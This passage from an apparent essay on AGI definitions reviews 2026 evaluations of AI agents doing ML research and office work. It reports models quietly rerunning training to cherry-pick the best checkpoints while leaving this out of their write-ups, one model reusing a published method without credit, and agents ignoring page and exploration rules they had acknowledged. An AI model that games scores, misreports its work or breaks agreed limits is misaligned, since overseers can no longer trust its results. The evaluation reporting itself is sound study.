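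On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method slowed training, and with equal training time the part that followed the task's rules achieved only 15%. It also seemed to copy earlier methods. Fable 5's technique made no improvement.

When they got stuck, both models reran almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This is repeated sampling with a noisy verifier. If a useless method has normally distributed scores, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. More runs would make the method look even better without improving it. The write-ups barely mentioned the reruns or left them out, so a person would have to check everything.

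Newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper during training but still didn't fully solve the task, so carrying out a good idea was hard, as well as coming up with one. Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it.

The test covers only one method, and it sets a high standard because SDPO is a published success and Epoch didn't count the human researchers who looked for a better training method and failed. The result is still evidence against expecting models of mid-2026 to discover a better learning algorithm on their own. It also complicates the argument about verifiers, since these models failed even though the task had a clear score, while the physics agents succeeded without an answer key. Having a way to check answers matters, but so does how far the answer is from methods the model already knows.

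### Research with no score to improve

Kirgis and colleagues removed the score. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that LLMs adopt, and the other was how to detect a change in the kind of data a model receives. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for reasoning and a separate budget for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as conference submissions and gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

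The agents handled the engineering without help and ran hundreds of experiments. One of them fixed four rented machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the researchers' early ideas. But the persona agent planned to explore for 42 hours and settled on a method after five. The other tested six approaches, rejected them all on weak evidence within 14 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

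If anything, these agents searched too little, so reliance on brute force does not explain their failure. They gave up on promising directions after a few poor experiments and never started again. The result supports the sceptical conclusion that LLMs with search fall short on open-ended work, but not the commenter's reason for it.

The agents also had a verifier of sorts. They sent their drafts to another copy of the model for review, and over about fifteen rounds it never accepted one. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised, but it listed fatal problems alongside trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. In terms of the shopping trip, they could list the constraints but couldn't tell which ones were binding. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

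The agents also broke constraints in their instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and the agents ignored rules about exploration that they had acknowledged at the start. The respondent's idea that an answer will satisfy the constraints in a query seems to hold less well when the query is several days old and followed by much other text.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same problems, except that Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days. Two research questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and some of the researchers disclose that they were already sceptical of runaway AI progress. Stronger models have since come out. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research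 are also getting harder to measure.

More recently, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 ordinary office tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average score of 65% against a list of criteria. Hong (2026) tested their successors in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and neither met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. Models at this level are useful assistants, but somebody still has to find and fix their mistakes.

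### How the answer depends on the definition of AGI

If AGI has to cover the full range of human intellectual work, the rejected papers and Epoch's office tasks are enough to show that the systems of late 2026 don't qualify. The respondent held that matching human results is enough even if the process is different, but the systems don't yet match human results on this work.

Other definitions are easier to meet. The one in Goertzel's book included learning to solve unfamiliar problems. A model that gets better at a board game over ten attempts, or works out the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game, meets a modest version of that requirement. But Hendrycks and colleagues' definition would exclude a system with a serious weakness in long-term memory, even if it had proved many theorems.

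It also matters whether AGI has to be a single model. Suppose developers could train an LLM for any new job in a few weeks, provided they could find a way to grade the work. No one model would be general in the sense the commenter had in mind, but the developers and their models together could take on most paid work, and an employer might not care about the difference. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* judges systems by how fast they adapt. By that standard, the need for extra training would be a delay, and its seriousness would depend on how long the training took.

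Byrnes's standard is much harder to meet. No individual could invent language and science alone, so a fair test would leave a large group of AI systems to develop a new field over a long period without human help. Nobody has run such a test. Even if Byrnes and the commenter are right that LLMs are not AGI, AGI may not be far away, because an LLM with search could discover the algorithm that Byrnes thinks is missing.
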